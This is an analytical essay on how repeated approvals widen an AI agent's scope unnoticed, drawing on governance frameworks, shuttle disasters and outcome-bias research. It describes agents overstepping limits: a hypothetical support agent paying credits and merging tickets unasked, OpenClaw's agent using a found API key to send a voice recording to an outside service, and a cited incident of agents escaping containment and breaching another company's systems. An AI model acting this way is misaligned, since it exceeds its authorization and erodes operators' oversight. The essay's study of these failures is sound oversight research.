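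Similar tools exist for agents. Classmethod's *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve* describes one, Claude Code's /fewer-permission-prompts command. The command scans up to 50 recent sessions, including sessions from other projects, and counts the commands and tool calls in them. It then adds up to 20 that occurred at least three times to the allow-rules in the project's shared settings. It considers only read-only calls and leaves out any that could run arbitrary code, so the direct risk is small. But the settings file doesn't record why a rule was added, so a teammate who opens it later can't tell that the rule is there because somebody ran a command three times.

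*AgentGuardian* (2026) goes further and learns a whole access policy from behavior. It records an agent's tool calls during a staging period, generates rules from them, and then raises an alert or stops the agent when a call breaks a rule. The method assumes that everything in the staging period was benign. For the support agent, the result would depend heavily on how long that period lasted. The agent began merging tickets in its third week, so if staging had lasted two weeks, the first merge would have set off an alert and someone would have had to decide whether to allow it. A four-week period would have made merging part of the policy without anyone deciding.

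Learned rules have an advantage because a policy based on what an agent has used may be much narrower than the credentials the agent started with. The tools could also store each rule with its log entry and the name of whoever accepted it, so the reviewer could see that merging was observed before it was permitted, and the date it was permitted.

### What official frameworks ask for

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states this purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation. For a high-risk system, the provider must write the technical documentation before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. Organizations that deploy the system must follow the instructions for use.

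These duties do not apply yet. They are in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, and the start date for those sections changed this year, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. The original start date was August 2, 2026. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The support agent would probably never come under these rules, since the high-risk category mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

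NIST, the US standards agency, published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework asks organizations to document a system's intended purposes and the settings in which they will use it, and to specify its "targeted application scope". It also asks them to keep an inventory of their AI systems and to be able to switch off any whose results are inconsistent with the intended use.

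Either framework would give the reviewer a statement of purpose. For the support agent, it might be "answers customers' billing questions", which is accurate but doesn't settle the question about merging.

Of the three frameworks, only Singapore's was written specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the first version in January as guidance, so this framework is also voluntary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the current text, version 1.5, published on May 20 and updated on June 5. It suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents, and recommends that organizations clearly record each delegation of authority and keep all agent identities and permissions in a central catalogue.

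The new version adds advice on managing changes, including that organizations should define what triggers a review, such as a modified tool or anomalous behavior, and match the review to the risk. A small edit to a prompt may get a light check, while a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full governance review. This advice comes closest to addressing the support agent's case, since paying credits without approval is plainly a change in autonomy. But someone has to recognize that change to trigger the review, and the shift supervisor saw only a quicker way to settle a ticket.

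One of IMDA's case studies contains a scope record that would pass the reviewer's test. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which kinds of expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those limits. The credential covers one payroll cycle, so the director has to state the scope again every month. This is the company's own account, and payroll suits the method unusually well because the work hardly changes from month to month.

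### How well developers document their agents

In early 2025, Casper, Bailey and colleagues wrote in *The AI Agent Index* that no structured framework existed for documenting agents' intended uses, components and safety features, so they built a public database to document them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) did the same for fewer agents, in more detail, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*.

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 widely used products, chosen from 95 candidates, that met its criteria at the end of 2025. Its researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each product, such as the agent's tools, approval requirements and safety tests. They used public information and did not test the agents. A second person checked every entry. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections, and 23% responded in some form, though only four offered substantive comments.

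Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. In the eight fields on safety, 135 of 240 entries were empty, or about 56%.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents with tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Only four products had a system card for the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An empty field means the team found nothing public, so a developer may still have the document or share it with customers.

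The support agent resembles the enterprise products, which had the most gaps. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business customer creates an agent by filling in a prompt template. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product. The platform can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. A reviewer at the customer's company would therefore have her company's template entries but little information about the rest of the agent.

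The index measures what developers publish. There seems to be no comparable survey of the registers and prompts that operators keep for themselves, where a line about merging would appear, so the evidence for the first premise is uneven. None of these records lists everything an agent may do, except perhaps for narrow work like the payroll run. In Claude Code, at least, approving an action leaves the instructions unchanged by default. Whether the premise is right to say "often" depends on how often operators update the instructions afterwards, which is unknown.

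### Whether a record can be complete

One objection is that the reviewer's test demands too much, since an agent's instructions always leave some steps open. A longer list might even do harm, because readers who see forty permitted actions may assume that the forty-first is forbidden when nobody thought of it. On this view, the company should judge each new habit as it appears and stop worrying about the document.

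The objection is right about lists. But a record can leave actions out and still help with them if it states a purpose, a few firm limits and who decides the cases it doesn't cover. For the support agent, it might read:

> The agent answers billing questions so that each customer gets one correct answer. It drafts refunds and credits but never pays them. The head of support decides anything not covered here and adds the decision below, with the date and the reason.

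This is barely longer than the original instructions. Merging duplicates fits the purpose because it gives each customer one answer, but the text doesn't mention it, so the decision belongs to the head of support. If she approves, the reviewer will find a dated entry with a reason. If there is no entry, the reviewer will know that the merging never got the decision it needed, but not whether the supervisor had noticed it. The small credits are a simpler case because the second sentence rules them out. The experiments that added or removed a clear statement of scope suggest that it may also restrain the agent directly.

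The purpose gives less guidance on closing tickets. An agent could reasonably argue that a customer who writes "thanks, got it" has had the one correct answer, and the supervisor could agree without asking anyone. The record works only if someone notices that it doesn't cover a case and passes the case on. IMDA suggests a stricter default, in which the system refuses any new kind of action for which the organization has no approval policy. That would have stopped the first merge until the head of support replied, and meanwhile some customers would have kept getting two different answers about the same charge.

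## How repeated acceptance turns exceptions into the standard

The second premise of the erosion argument is that each accepted exception becomes the baseline for the next, as when the supervisor judged the small credits against the closed tickets. People studied this long before AI agents existed, mostly by asking after an accident why sensible people had tolerated the warning signs. The accident record supports the premise fairly well, but the best-known laboratory evidence for it has not held up.

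### Vaughan's definition

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Diane Vaughan, 1996) describes normalization of deviance as a process in which insiders get used to departures from their own earlier standard in small steps, until the result would alarm an outsider seeing it for the first time. Vaughan found the same sequence before one shuttle flight after another: engineers saw a sign of possible danger, managers formally acknowledged the added risk, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew.

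At first, the deviance was in the hardware, where a seal did not behave as its designers had predicted. In the support company, the agent is like the seal, and the supervisor is like the managers who kept deciding that the seal's behavior was acceptable.

### The O-rings, 1977 to 1986

Each shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup for the first, and a layer of putty was supposed to shield both from the burning gas. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

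The first unexpected result came in a 1977 ground pressure test, when the two sides of a joint bent apart instead of closing together as Thiokol's analysis had predicted. Thiokol's engineers didn't think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". His branch chief signed memos making the same objection in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

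In November 1980, NASA put the joint in category 1R of its Critical Items List. The 1 meant a complete failure could destroy the shuttle, and the R meant the joint had a working backup. Yet according to the same entry, engineers did not know whether the second ring would seal if the first one failed after pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum.

Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, when it burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring on the second shuttle mission. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system in 1982.

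Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring could stop working once the joint opened. In December they removed the R from the joint's rating to show that a leak past the first ring could destroy the vehicle. The shuttle program required such systems to survive a single failure, so the joint no longer met the rules for flight. NASA approved a waiver on March 28, 1983, and the next shuttle flew on April 4.

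In February 1984, a mission came back with erosion in two joints. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal, which left a safety margin of 0.005 inches. Marshall's problem report listed the remedial action as "none required". On March 30, senior managers cleared the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", although the standard had previously allowed none.

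One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the damage more frequent. After assembly, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the rings, and by that February they had raised the pressure from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The air seems to have blown holes in the putty, which let the hot gas through. Only one of the first nine flights had a problem in a field joint, a joint that workers assemble at the launch site. After the official change to the higher pressure, more than half of the missions had one.

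In 1985, eight of nine flights returned with erosion, soot or signs of heat at a joint. The coldest flight was in January, when the joints were at 53°F. On that flight, gas got past a primary ring and heated the ring behind it.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers argued against launching *Challenger* in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, company executives and Marshall project managers rejected calls for a delay. The Rogers Commission found that the people who made the final decision did not know that Thiokol had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still objected after management reversed that advice. The joint temperature at launch was 31°F. A joint in the right booster failed, and all seven astronauts died.

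This history fits the second premise because NASA and Thiokol came to regard more damage as acceptable. Contrary to the usual account, the damage itself didn't keep getting deeper, and the 0.053 inches from 1981 remained the worst erosion of a primary ring in a field joint on any recovered booster. The final departure from the standard was also of a new kind, because no shuttle had flown with its joints nearly so cold, and years of approved erosion at 53°F and above provided little evidence about how the joints would perform at 31°F. The supervisor made a similar leap on a far smaller scale, since a month of correctly closed tickets shows very little about whether an agent should pay out money.

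### Following the rules

Vaughan expected to find misconduct. She used rule violations as the test for it and studied the three most controversial ones closely. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her recalling her discovery that the actions were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The Commission had treated NASA's waivers as arbitrary, for example, but waiving a requirement was itself a formal procedure. In her account, engineers and managers drifted toward disaster while following the rules, holding the required reviews and repeatedly finding reasons to fly.

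Some of the Commission's findings fit this account less well. Marshall did not track the 1981 erosion the way it tracked other flight anomalies, and the 1983 waiver bypassed the board that normally handled changes to requirements, although members of that board signed it. The Commission also blamed managers at Marshall and Thiokol for not telling senior officials about a hazard they knew or should have known about. Still, the most important decisions were signed and went through official channels, so requiring a sign-off for every exception may not keep an operator's standards from weakening.

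The Challenger case also fits poorly with the erosion argument's first premise, that approvals leave the written record out of date. NASA did update its record when it changed the joint's rating from 1R to 1 and granted the waiver, but the update did not change what people believed. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in approving the waiver, testified that he had assumed the second ring would work except when the parts happened to fit badly. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver mentioned that assumption. Several documents that tracked the erosion still listed the joint as 1R long after the change. For the support company, a dated line reading "small credits approved" could have the same weakness if it left out that the supervisor had checked only a few.

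### Columbia's foam and Boeing's MCAS

NASA lost a second shuttle after a similar history. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank, and the original requirements did not allow debris from the tank to strike the orbiter. Foam came off from the first flight onward. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Crews got used to repairing the dents between flights, and managers came to treat foam as a maintenance matter. In October 2002, a large piece from one part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA kept flying while it studied the problem. Two missions later, foam from the same part broke open *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. The written requirement stayed in force throughout, so anyone who compared the flights with it could have seen that they did not meet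 it.

MCAS, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* recounts how it began as a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded what MCAS could do and let it act on readings from a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor readings then led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed.

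The safety documents appear to have become outdated. In March 2019, the *Seattle Times* reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave to the US aviation regulator listed a limit of 0.6 degrees for each MCAS movement of the tail, while the version in service could move it 2.5 degrees. Some of the regulator's engineers learned the larger figure only after the first crash. Boeing replied that the regulator had considered the final configuration. Even so, engineers who relied on that analysis would have judged a system about a quarter as powerful as the real one.

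MCAS is the closest of these cases to the support agent, because in both the software came to do more than its written description allowed. But Boeing's engineers designed each expansion of MCAS, whereas the support agent started each new behavior on its own.

### Twelve small approvals

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose a number S₀ could measure the width of an agent's scope, and that each approval accepts behavior 10% wider than the last. After n approvals, the scope is

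Sₙ = S₀ × 1.1ⁿ

| Approvals | Compared with the previous approval | Compared with the original scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% wider | 1.1 times as wide |
| 4 | 10% wider | 1.5 times as wide |
| 8 | 10% wider | 2.1 times as wide |
| 12 | 10% wider | 3.1 times as wide |

A reviewer who looks only at the middle column sees the same modest request twelve times, but one who checks the last column and refuses anything more than 25% wider than the original would refuse the third request.

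Compounding accounts for only part of the growth. If each approval added 10% of the original scope instead of 10% of the latest scope, twelve approvals would still make the scope 2.2 times as wide. Measuring each expansion against the latest scope speeds up the growth, but it does more harm by hiding how much the scope has grown in total.

The growth also depends on the steps staying the same size. If each were half as large as the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the scope would level off at about 1.2 times the original, however many approvals followed. An operator who is settling on the right job description for an agent might produce this pattern. A run of small approvals doesn't by itself show that anything is eroding, so it helps to know whether the steps are shrinking.

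A percentage scale like this can't represent real scope, because it doesn't show when an agent takes a new kind of action. Moving from closing tickets to paying credits looked like a small step to the supervisor, but it was the first time the agent had spent money.

### Experiments on gradual change

*When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) provides direct evidence that people accept gradual change more readily than sudden change. Participants looked at 16 photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside. The jar always held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

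The abrupt group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, and then the estimates jumped to about $14. The gradual group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 at the same point, so both groups judged identical estimates from round 11 on. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check, made one time in ten, found it too far off. In the first experiment, with 76 people, the gradual group approved 52% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group approved 24%.

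The other three experiments varied the incentives or the task:

- After 12 rounds of judging, participants made their own estimates and earned money only if these were accurate. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, so the slow rise seemed to have affected what people saw in the jar.
- With a fixed payment, whatever they decided, the gradual group approved 31% of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 16%.
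- When participants earned a dollar for each correct verdict, the figures were 19% and 3%.

These results probably aren't reliable, but if they were, they would come close to demonstrating the second premise. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the results. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had access to the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists one attempt for this paper, which failed.

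*The Fraudulent Science of Success* reports that a Harvard investigation concluded Gino had committed research misconduct in four papers, which is a further reason for caution. This paper is not one of the four, and she maintains her innocence, according to *Inside an Academic Scandal*, Bazerman's book on the affair. One failed replication can't prove that gradual change has no effect on reviewers, but the figure of 52% against 24% is not a sound basis for predicting what a supervisor will approve.

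Experiments on whether people's small infractions lead to larger ones have produced conflicting results. In *The Slippery Slope* (2015), people whose opportunities to cheat started small and grew cheated at twice the rate of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017) found the opposite in four experiments on bribery, where participants were more likely to commit severe corruption when they had a direct opportunity for it than when they had first engaged in minor forms. Nils Köbis, who led that research, suggests in the association's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up* that people may be reluctant to act corruptly repeatedly.

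Participants in both studies were deciding whether to cheat or bribe, whereas the supervisor was judging someone else's helpful conduct. Even the penny-jar participants were looking at false claims rather than anything helpful. The experiments therefore add little to what the accident cases showed about repeated acceptance turning exceptions into the standard. It clearly happens in organizations, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

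### Drift, workarounds and ordinary learning

Several related ideas describe gradual departures from a plan, and they lead an operator to look for problems in different places. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He calls the underlying process practical drift, in which local groups slowly adapt their work until it no longer matches the written procedures. Each group's habits make sense to its own members, but the mismatch becomes dangerous when the groups suddenly have to rely on one another. This can happen without anyone approving anything, whereas managers in the O-ring case approved a great deal.

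Sidney Dekker's *drift into failure* describes how a whole organization under competitive pressure moves toward the limit of safe operation through small adaptations, each of which makes the next easier to justify. These adaptations can involve staffing, budgets and maintenance as well as exceptions to a standard, so normalization of deviance can be one part of the drift.

Writers don't always distinguish these ideas. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* includes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant among its cases because operators habitually handled minor faults informally, without systematic reports or analysis. Practical drift seems to describe that case better, since the people who might have accepted or refused the workarounds didn't hear about them. The support agent falls somewhere between the two, because its supervisor knew about each habit and approved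 it, but the head of support may not have known about any of them.

Normalization can be hard to tell from learning while it is happening. An organization that relaxes a rule after finding it too strict is behaving sensibly, and the rival view to the erosion argument holds that operators who approve unplanned behavior are doing the same. The comparison of 0.090 with 0.095 inches was real engineering work, and it must have felt like learning to the people who did it. Its weakness was that it addressed how much erosion a ring could survive without explaining why gas was reaching the rings at all.

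Likewise, the supervisor's approval of merged tickets rested on new knowledge if the supervisor had found out why customers write twice and checked that merging never caused a second question to be missed, but not if the supervisor had only got used to seeing merged tickets.

### Accidents as evidence

People studied the main cases because they all ended in disaster. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* acknowledges this. It chose cases with exhaustive records, which exist because investigators examined what happened after people had died. The cases can show how acceptance builds up, but not how often it ends badly. Measuring that would require counting all the organizations that tolerated a similar departure, including the many where nothing happened.

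The O-ring record includes a tolerated departure from the intended design that did no harm, at least until 1984. The Air Force's Titan rocket had joints similar to the shuttle's but with a single ring, and its designers also meant to keep hot gas away from the ring. In March 1984, George Morefield, an engineer at another booster contractor, told NASA that gas had routinely broken through the putty and reached the ring in Titan test motors. By then, Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure. Thiokol had cited Titan's record in its case for keeping the shuttle joint, but Morefield thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. If *Challenger* had survived, the shuttle's seals might have become another obscure example of engineers tolerating something that turned out not to matter.

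The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now that cold is known to have been the danger. In the data that the Rogers Commission compiled, test motors fired on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F showed no ring damage, while gas blew past two rings on a flight in October 1985 at 75°F. An engineer who had only those figures could reasonably have doubted that temperature explained the problem. The frequency of the damage was clearer, and a reviewer who returned to the original expectation that the rings would have no contact with hot gas could have seen a problem without knowing about the cold.

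A systematic review only partly addresses the problem of selected cases. In 2023, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* reports that they found evidence of it in every sector, so NASA was probably not unusual. But the review was qualitative and covered studies that applied the concept, so the reviewers were likely to find evidence of it. Operators can't use the review to estimate what share of accepted exceptions later cause harm.

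These objections limit what the second premise can support. The O-ring and foam cases show the baseline shifting over several years, in an organization with far more reviewers than the support company has. They don't show that the end result is usually bad. The erosion argument depends only on the shift, because its conclusion is that scope grows without a decision, which could happen without any customer being worse off.

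### Applying the idea to AI

Two recent works with nearly identical titles apply Vaughan's idea to different subjects in AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger writes about systems in use. He applies the phrase to a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. He regards these models as unreliable and untrusted parts of any system, so the deviance is treating them as trustworthy because nothing has gone wrong so far. Willison (2025) linked to the essay in December and connected it to his own worry that people might not care about prompt injection until it caused serious and visible economic harm.

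Rehberger's subject overlaps with the approval of unplanned behavior but is wider. For example, it would be deviance in Rehberger's sense if an operator stopped reading an agent's output, even if the agent did only what it was asked to do.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, from September 2026, is about the laboratories that build the models. It names four mechanisms that it finds in past disasters and sees again in AI companies:

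- Production pressure makes safety work look like a source of delay.
- False assurance from prior success treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of labor keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to depend on the companies they oversee.

Some of this also applies to operators. The supervisor let the credits stand because the first few were correct, which is a small case of false assurance. The head of support remained unaware of the credits without anyone needing to hide them. The mechanism involving regulators has no obvious counterpart in a company that runs one support agent.

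Both works argue by analogy. The paper on laboratories acknowledges that "consistency is not proof", since the same staff departures and policy revisions would also appear if the companies were learning under difficult conditions. It also cites a serious incident from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and broke into another company's systems. But the incident alone doesn't show that a series of accepted exceptions led to it.

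The analogy also has a weak point, because engineers could take a booster apart and measure how much of a ring was missing, whereas a laboratory often can't tell whether a model's odd behavior is a warning or normal variation. The paper argues that this makes the danger worse. The difference may be smaller for an operator if someone reviews the log, because merged tickets and issued credits can be counted almost as easily as damaged rings.

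Its recommendations on the burden of proof are also useful to operators. By the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that the flight was unsafe, when the managers who wanted to launch should have had to show that it was safe. The paper recommends that laboratories treat earlier successes as "precedent rather than proof" and require new evidence before each expansion. Under this rule, the first unrequested credit at the support company would have needed its own justification, and the good record on closing tickets would not have been enough.

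The paper also proposes a partial test for distinguishing normalization from learning, based on what preceded each change in a company's safety policy. Changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance. The support company could do something similar by comparing the dates of its approvals with the length of its ticket queue. Approvals that cluster in the busiest weeks, with no record of anyone checking the agent's work, would suggest that the supervisor was accepting whatever shortened the queue.

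## Whether a good result is a reason to accept the behavior

The shift supervisor let the small credits stand because a few of them had proved correct. The third premise of the erosion argument is that people generally approve unplanned behavior because of results like these. That is a problem only if a good result is a poor reason to approve the behavior, and there is a serious argument that it is a good reason.

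People disagree partly because they use the same result to answer two different questions. One look at two merged duplicate tickets may be enough for the supervisor to realize that the company wants duplicates merged, but it takes far more evidence to tell whether the agent will keep merging the right tickets.

### Learning a job by watching it done

People write instructions before the work starts, and often someone else does the work. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes work-as-imagined, the job as planners and managers picture it, from work-as-done, the job as it actually happens. He argues that the two always differ because no plan covers every shortage, interruption and odd case. In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), he objects to treating workers' adjustments simply as violations, since they are also why work usually goes well. Unions have long exploited this reliance on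 adjustments with the work-to-rule, a protest in which employees slow a business down by following its procedures exactly.

The support company's two sentences of instructions described work-as-imagined. They didn't cover customers who write twice about the same charge, and banning everything they didn't mention would have kept the agent from helping those customers.

Research on positive deviance looks for useful departures from normal practice. In its best-known case, in Vietnam in the early 1990s, Jerry and Monique Sternin of Save the Children looked for well-nourished children in very poor villages. Some parents were adding tiny shrimps, crabs and sweet potato greens to their young children's meals, although these foods were customarily considered unsuitable for them. The Sternins then helped other families do the same. A rule enforcing the customary diet would have eliminated the villages'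 best feeding practice.

Health researchers have used the same approach in hospitals. Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues studied a few of the hospitals that were fastest at opening a heart attack patient's blocked artery after arrival, to find out what was unusual about them. Then, in *Strategies for Reducing the Door-to-Balloon Time in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (2006), they surveyed 365 hospitals about 28 specific practices. Only six were significantly associated with faster treatment, including letting emergency doctors call in the catheter team themselves.

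Bradley and colleagues used good results to find practices worth testing, and most of the practices they listed did not pass. The supervisor noticed that merging saved time, which was a good reason to look into merging, but did not go on to test it.

Hollnagel's theory also gives only limited support to judging behavior by its results. He holds that the same kinds of adjustment produce both successes and failures, so a success shows only that an adjustment suited the conditions at the time. His argument also depends on workers knowing a good deal about the consequences of their choices. A nurse who skips a step will often see the patient again, but an agent that closes a ticket may never find out that the customer gave up and moved to a competitor.

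### A voice message nobody had planned for

Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people talk to through WhatsApp and similar apps. In an interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he describes a surprise from its early days. His prototype passed WhatsApp messages to a coding agent on his computer, and could handle text and images but not sound. On a trip to Marrakesh, he was in a hurry and sent it a voice message without thinking, asking about a restaurant, and the agent answered.

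Steinberger asked how it had done that. As he retells the agent's explanation, it had taken these steps:

1. It received a file with no extension, looked at the first few bytes and recognized an audio format called Opus.
2. It converted the file with ffmpeg, a common media program.
3. It looked for Whisper, a speech recognition program, and found that it wasn't installed.
4. It found a key for OpenAI's paid service and used curl, a program for transferring data, to send the recording there for transcription.

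Steinberger was delighted. He thought step 4 was especially clever because installing Whisper would have meant downloading a model and waiting. According to Fortune (2026), the "magic" of agents solving problems he hadn't programmed them for motivated him to keep building.

It is hard to say that he should have been annoyed. He had asked a question, and the agent couldn't answer without knowing what the recording said, so transcribing it was a detail his request left open. The way the agent did so is more questionable, because it used a credential that, as far as the story goes, nobody had given it for this purpose, and it sent a recording of his voice to an outside company. That comes close to what Anthropic calls overeager behavior.

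None of this mattered much in Marrakesh because Steinberger was the developer, the operator and the user. The voice was his, the key presumably was too, and he could object to anything he disliked. Suppose the support agent did the same with a customer's voicemail. The customer would never have agreed to send the recording to OpenAI, and the key might belong to another team, which would get the bill. The customer would still receive a quick, correct answer, so a supervisor who looked only at the answer would see nothing wrong.

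An operator can approve the result without approving the method. Steinberger could have accepted voice messages as part of the agent's job, given it a key for transcription and told it not to use any other keys it found. Instead, he said roughly "Oh wow", which doesn't distinguish approving the result from approving the method.

Soon afterwards, Steinberger put the agent in a public Discord chat before he had built a sandbox to limit what it could reach. It had an instruction to listen only to him, and some visitors tried to hack it. An agent's readiness to use any key it finds is much less appealing when strangers can talk to it than when only its owner can.

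### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Steinberger could judge the method as well as the answer because he asked about the method and understood the reply. Most people find it hard to judge the two separately. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people rate the same decision differently once they know how it turned out.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and probably give him five more years, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Students read this case twice, some way apart, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. They rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician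 had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

Three more experiments, with 41, 40 and 29 participants, found the same bias in other medical cases and in simple bets on a roulette wheel. People thought less of a safe choice when they learned that the bet not taken would have paid more. Most people seem to know that outcomes shouldn't count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the first group about this, and the seven who agreed showed the bias anyway.

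The fifth experiment is the closest to the supervisor's situation because it was about delegation. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate would choose between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card won them $20 each and a black card won nothing. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. The classmate chose one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after these two choices, the students said how willing they were to let the classmate make the next two.

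| What happened | More willing to delegate | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classmate won twice | 18 | 1 | 37 |
| Classmate lost twice | 5 | 20 | 30 |

In half the cases, the losing classmate had made the better choice. Drawing a black card from the mystery deck is a reason to switch to the ordinary one, and drawing a red card is a reason to stay. The winners in these cases switched despite drawing a red card, and students still became more willing to trust them. But more than half of the students didn't change their minds, so the bias is only a tendency.

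These are small samples of students from a single university, but the basic effect also appeared in a much larger study. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass scenario online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The 44 participants who thought outcomes shouldn't count, or probably shouldn't, also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 versus 0.96).

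Neither version of the bypass experiment included people who weren't told the outcome. This matters for the erosion argument because the difference could come entirely from failures lowering ratings. If so, the supervisor's correct credits might look no better than they would have before anyone knew the result. The card experiment partly addresses this because it measured willingness to delegate beforehand and found that it rose in 18 of 56 students after wins. But the students also learned about the decks in between, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outcome either.

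The supervisor also knew less than Baron and Hershey's participants, who were given all the relevant probabilities, so the outcome was irrelevant to the quality of the decision they judged. The supervisor did not know how often the agent would get a credit wrong, so a correct credit was evidence about that. Baron and Hershey acknowledge this kind of case with the example of drawing a card from a deck of unknown composition, which tells you something about the deck. The third premise should therefore be that people tend to infer more from results than the results support, not that results are irrelevant.

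### Near misses that look like successes

A result can also be correct by luck. Suppose the support agent treats two tickets as duplicates when the surname and the amount match. It has been right so far only because no two customers with the same surname have yet complained about charges of the same amount in the same week. The log shows only correct merges, with nothing to distinguish the ones that were nearly wrong.

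Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied how people judge near misses, in which chance helps avert a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They gave similar ratings to the managers who had succeeded and those who had been lucky, and rated both significantly higher than the managers who had failed.

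In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, describes a similar experiment in which participants operated a simulated Mars rover. A severe sandstorm was very likely, and a storm had a 40% chance of destroying the rover's wheels. About three quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged chose to keep driving, compared with 13% of the others.

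A rover that keeps surviving storms may be tougher than its designers thought, so the drivers could reasonably lower the 40% risk estimate a little. A few escapes don't justify much of a change, though, because a rover that really faces a 40% risk will survive three storms in a row about one time in five (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22). Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people had lowered their estimates, and concluded that the near misses made them feel safer without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability.

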